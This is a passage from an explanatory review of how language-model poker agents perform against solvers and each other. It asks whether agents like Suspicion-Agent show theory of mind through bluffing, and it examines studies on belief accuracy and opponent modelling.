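The rules-only version took the first move on the program's list and did as well as plain GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 with the rules clearly did better than both. The two Claude models with the rules also lost less than the rules-only version, but those differences could be due to chance. All three combinations of model and rules lost less to GTO Wizard AI than Slumbot, a solver-based program that won the 2018 Annual Computer Poker Competition, did in a separate match. Slumbot lost 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands. Li and colleagues note that this comparison is indirect, since the models never played Slumbot.

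Other recent tests have models play each other. In *Game Arena* (2026), GPT-5.2 finished clearly ahead of nine other models. *Poker Arena* (2026) ran 50 tournaments with seven models, 1,000 hands in all. Claude won the most chips but ranked fifth on the average of nine measures of skill. Grok ranked first on that average and second in chips.

*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) contains the newest ranking, which is from November 2026 and rates 28 models by Elo, an estimate of relative strength based on match results. GPT-6 Astra leads with 439, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 417 and GPT-5.5 with 412. The margins of error for first and third place overlap, so GPT-6 Astra may not be much stronger at poker than GPT-5.5, which lost to GTO Wizard AI. The ratings compare the models only with one another, so they don't show whether GPT-6 Astra would break even against an equilibrium player.

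## Do its bluffs show theory of mind?

Suspicion-Agent's play is reasonable evidence that GPT-4 could pick up an opponent's habits from a record of earlier hands and adjust to them. It is weak evidence of second-order modelling, because none of the agent's opponents formed beliefs about it, and its developers did not check whether GPT-4's stated beliefs were accurate or affected its moves.

### The case for theory of mind

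Guo and colleagues argue that GPT-4 has a strong capacity for higher-order theory of mind, which includes second-order modelling. When asked, GPT-4 described how the opponent probably saw it, card by card. It raised with weak cards when it expected the opponent to fold. Its style also changed from one opponent to the next:

| Opponent | How the opponent played | How the agent played |
|---|---|---|
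| CFR or CFR+ | Often folded weak hands | Raised more, even with weak cards |
| DMC | Raised with both its weakest and its strongest hands | Raised less, called and folded more |
| DQN | Almost always raised with middling or strong hands, never folded | Raised less than in any other match |
| NFSP | Always called, never folded | Raised less and called more than against CFR |

Raising less against DQN and NFSP was the right adjustment, because bluffs could not make them fold. Part of the drop against DQN may come from the limit of two raises per round, which an opponent who keeps raising uses up. That limit cannot explain the drop against NFSP, which never raised. Raising more against CFR is harder to defend, because extra bluffs cannot profit on average against an equilibrium strategy.

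The agent also bluffed in Coup, where players can claim the power of a character they do not hold and opponents can challenge the claim. In the paper's example, the agent works out which character the opponent lacks and claims to be that character to block the opponent's actions. The bluff is more believable when the opponent holds no copy of the character. The standard deck has three copies of each of five characters, so at the start of a two-player game, an opponent with no copy should see a 42% chance that the other player has one, compared with 29% for an opponent with one copy. Choosing a bluff for this reason means considering what the opponent can rule out. But this is a single example selected by the developers, who give no win rate for Coup.

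Guo and colleagues also cite work by Michal Kosinski, who found that language models could solve false-belief stories about as well as six-year-old children. In a typical story, someone moves an object while its owner is away, and the model must predict where the owner will look. Tomer Ullman replied in 2023 that trivial changes to the stories, such as making a container transparent, caused GPT-3.5 to fail. The dispute was still open in April 2026, when Lin and Hou argued in *Readable Minds* that single answers to short stories are a poor test of an ability that people use over many interactions. Repeated card games are one alternative test.

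### Comparing the planning modes

The most direct evidence that the theory-of-mind prompts helped comes from comparing vanilla planning, which lacks them, with first-order and second-order planning. The table shows the agent's net chips over 100 hands.

| Opponent | Vanilla | First-order | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMC, both versions of the paper | −72 | −26 | +24 |
| CFR, 2023 preprint | −94 | −10 | +37 |

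In the 2024 version, vanilla planning lost 89 chips to CFR+ and second-order planning lost 22.

By the rough estimate used for the main results, the difference in chips won between two 100-hand matches has a standard deviation of about 64 chips. Second-order planning did 96 chips better than vanilla planning against DMC and 67 chips better against CFR+. Combined, these gaps are about 1.8 standard deviations above zero, so the added prompts probably helped.

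The evidence that the second-order questions helped is much weaker. Second-order planning did 50 chips better than first-order planning against DMC and 47 chips better against CFR, and both differences are less than one standard deviation. If the two modes were equally good, second-order planning would still score higher against both opponents one time in four. If the true difference were half a chip per hand, distinguishing it from zero with 95% confidence would take about 620 hands with each mode.

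### Simpler explanations

Bluffing does not require a model of another mind. Začiragić, Plaat and Batenburg (2025) had DQN and CFR play each other at Leduc Hold'em and logged their actions. Neither algorithm attributes beliefs to its opponent, yet both bluffed. They did so at different rates, but roughly the same share of each one's bluffs made the other fold.

The second-order prompts may also have made GPT-4 more aggressive in general. Guo and colleagues report that the agent often raised as a bluff after CFR or DMC checked. A fixed rule of raising whenever the opponent checks would produce much the same behavior, and GPT-4 could have learned that rule in training, since it is common poker advice.

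Results from other models fit this explanation. With the same prompts, GPT-3.5, Llama3-8B and Phi3-medium all won more chips from DMC than GPT-4 did, even though Guo and colleagues describe GPT-3.5's theory of mind as much weaker than GPT-4's. If good second-order reasoning were what beat DMC, GPT-4 should have had an advantage. The differences between models could be luck, but they don't suggest that better reasoning about beliefs won more chips.

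A more basic problem is that the opponents had no beliefs about the agent. Each followed a fixed strategy and responded to a raise based on its own card, the public card and the betting so far. Knowing how often an opponent folded in each situation would tell a player everything useful about it, and that takes only first-order modelling. GPT-4 may still have imagined what its opponent believed, as a person might when playing against a computer, but it could not win more in these matches by getting those beliefs right.

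Second-order planning may have helped simply by getting GPT-4 to consider that a raise might make the opponent fold. A first-order prompt asking how often the opponent folds to a raise might have worked just as well.

One way to test the aggression explanation would be to replace the questions about beliefs with an instruction to raise more often with weak cards. If the agent then raised as often and won as many chips as it did with the questions, the questions would have added only aggression.

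Another test would pit the agent against an opponent who folds easily for 50 hands and then calls every raise. An agent that reads its opponent should soon stop bluffing, while a merely aggressive one would continue. A test of second-order modelling would need an opponent who reacts to the agent's reputation, for example by calling more often after seeing it bluff. An agent that models this reaction should bluff less as soon as the opponent catches it bluffing, before the record contains any examples of the opponent's new behaviour.

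### Are the stated beliefs accurate?

*LLMs as Strategic Agents* (Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli, 2025) defines strategic thinking as forming coherent beliefs about others, evaluating possible actions and choosing based on those beliefs. By that standard, GPT-4's written beliefs should be reasonably accurate and should affect its moves. As *Instrumenting Failure* points out, Suspicion-Agent's developers scored it by chips and never compared its beliefs with a posterior.

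*Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair) makes that comparison for three other models, using total variation distance. For two sets of probabilities $p$ and $q$ over the same possibilities, this is

$$\text{TVD}(p,q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_x |p(x)-q(x)|$$

The distance between two sets of probabilities is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. For GPT-4's reading of the opponent's card in the worked bluff, the distance from the correct posterior is $(0.33+0.22+0.11)/2=0.33$.

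The study covered models with 12 to 14 billion parameters in five games, including Leduc Hold'em, with nearly 1.2 million decisions in its main runs. The average distance from the posterior was 0.250 for Qwen, 0.283 for OLMo and 0.288 for Mistral. A player who never updates did better, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because the study gives that player the exact posterior at the first decision of every hand.

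Later decisions are a better test of whether a model learns from what the opponent does. On these, the models averaged 0.42 to 0.43 (lower is better), about the same as or slightly better than the 0.42 to 0.49 from not updating. In Leduc Hold'em, Qwen did better than not updating (0.29 against 0.36), OLMo did worse (0.36 against 0.27) and Mistral did about the same (0.40 against 0.38).

Some errors were basic. Leduc has only two cards of each rank, so if a player's card matches the public card, the opponent cannot have that rank. The prompt stated this rule, but the models still sometimes gave that rank a positive probability.

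The posterior in this study assumes that the opponent plays an equilibrium strategy, but only one of the four opponents did. A model that correctly inferred the habits of one of the other three could therefore score badly. This matters for Suspicion-Agent, which is designed to find such habits.

A larger model also had trouble using an opponent's actions. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain collected 1,084 beliefs from Llama-3.1-70B in two-player poker. The beliefs were slightly closer to the odds based on the cards alone than to a posterior that also took account of the opponent's actions. GPT-4 made the opposite mistake in the worked bluff, where it read too much into a call.

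A model's internal activity may contain relevant information even when the belief it states is poor. Sobotka and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers to predict hidden facts about a game from a model's internal activity just before it chose a move. In three-player poker with a 20-card deck, for example, the classifiers predicted an opponent's card. The classifiers were more accurate than the model's own answers in four of five comparisons across three kinds of game.

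A classifier can sometimes compute an answer that the model has not. To check for this, the team trained similar classifiers on the information in the prompt alone. These came close to the original classifiers only when predicting how often an opponent chose each action, which takes little more than counting. They were near chance at identifying the opponent's type or the equilibrium, so the models had computed some of that information themselves.

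GPT-4 may likewise have had better information about an opponent's card than its written percentages reflected. But the beliefs that Sobotka and colleagues decoded gave too much weight to the first and latest observations, and they drifted further from Bayes' rule as a game went on. None of the five comparisons covered what an opponent believed about the model, so they are evidence only about first-order modelling.

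### Do beliefs affect the moves?

*Instrumenting Failure* also tests whether the models acted on their stated beliefs. At each decision, the researchers asked the model for a move and then, in a separate request, what it believed the opponent was hiding. They calculated which moves were best given that belief and compared the model's choice with a random legal move.

In match-ups where the move usually changed with the situation, Qwen's moves fitted its stated belief 19 percentage points more often than chance, Mistral's 17 points more often, and OLMo's 4 points less often. In Leduc Hold'em, Mistral made the same move every time it had the same options in the same seat, whatever card it held, so any agreement with its beliefs there was a coincidence. Some of this rigidity came from always taking the model's most likely answer. Adding a little randomness to the choice of answer made far fewer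 match-ups rigid but hardly changed the results on beliefs.

These figures probably understate how closely Suspicion-Agent's moves follow its beliefs. The models in the study did not see their stated belief when choosing a move, whereas Suspicion-Agent gives its card prediction to the planner. The study's request for a belief also assumed an opponent who could not be exploited, while its request for a move did not describe the opponent. Sobotka and colleagues found that internal beliefs influenced moves less than beliefs written into the prompt. Altering a model's internal activity to represent a different belief changed its moves only slightly.

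*Instrumenting Failure* cites a 2025 study by Elif Akata and colleagues in which GPT-4 correctly predicted that an opponent in a simpler game would alternate between two moves but did not act on this prediction.

Editing Suspicion-Agent's beliefs partway through a decision would test whether they affect its moves. In the worked bluff, GPT-4 predicted that after a raise, the opponent would think there was an 80% chance the agent had a King. A researcher could change that to 10%, leave everything else the same and ask GPT-4 to choose again. If it raised just as often, its second-order belief would not be causing the bluff.

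### Agents that keep notes on each other

Lin and Hou studied opponent modelling without Suspicion-Agent's detailed prompts. In each of 20 sessions, three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 Anthropic model, played up to 100 hands of Texas Hold'em. The researchers varied whether the agents could keep a file of notes between hands and whether they received advice on poker strategy, with five sessions for each of the four combinations.

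Another copy of the model rated the notes from 0 to 5. Notes with nothing about a particular opponent scored 0, predictions such as "he is probably weak when he checks" scored 3, and notes on how an opponent saw the agent scored 5. Agents with notes reached scores of 3 to 5, while agents without them stayed at 0 in all ten sessions. Lin and Hou conclude that memory is necessary and sufficient for this behaviour. But the ratings were based on the notes, and the researchers had told the agents without notes not to create any files. Those agents may have modelled their opponents without leaving anything to rate.

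Lin and Hou also counted two kinds of bluff. A simple bluff is a raise with a weak hand, whoever the opponent is. The agent makes a model-based bluff because its model of that opponent predicts a fold. The table shows the percentage of hands with each kind.

| Notes | Strategy advice | Simple bluffs | Model-based bluffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 25.0% | 18.2% |
| Yes | No | 16.4% | 11.6% |
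| No | Yes | 14.0% | 0% |
| No | No | 19.8% | 0% |

Simple bluffs were common in every condition, which is another reason not to treat bluffing as a sign of theory of mind. The zeros for model-based bluffs, like the ratings, are hard to interpret because agents without notes had nowhere to record a prediction.

The agents stated beliefs about each other with some prompting, since even those given no strategy advice were told to track their opponents. Of the 56 labels they gave opponents, 55.4% were right about the direction in which the opponent's play differed from the average, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. They did tend to give stronger labels to players with more unusual styles, so they may have noticed who stood out without reliably describing how.

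Some evidence suggests that the notes affected play. After an agent first labelled an opponent, its behaviour towards that opponent changed about twice as much as the behaviour of agents without notes changed at arbitrary points. But one of the study's tests showed no significant difference, and the events that led to the note could have changed the agent's play even without the note.

Agents with notes also followed a standard chart of starting hands less often, 67% of the time compared with 79% for agents without notes. Lin and Hou interpret this as exploiting opponents, but they acknowledge that the chart is too cautious for a three-player game. Departing from it may just have been better poker. Chip totals can't show which explanation is right, because all three players in a session had the same access to notes.

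This experiment has a major advantage over the Suspicion-Agent matches because the opponents wrote down what they thought of the agent. For example, one agent noted that an opponent had adapted to its re-raises, and researchers could check this against the opponent's notes from the same point in the session. Lin and Hou have released the notes, but their accuracy figure covers only how opponents played. Researchers could test second-order modelling directly by comparing the two sets of notes, instead of inferring it from bluffs.
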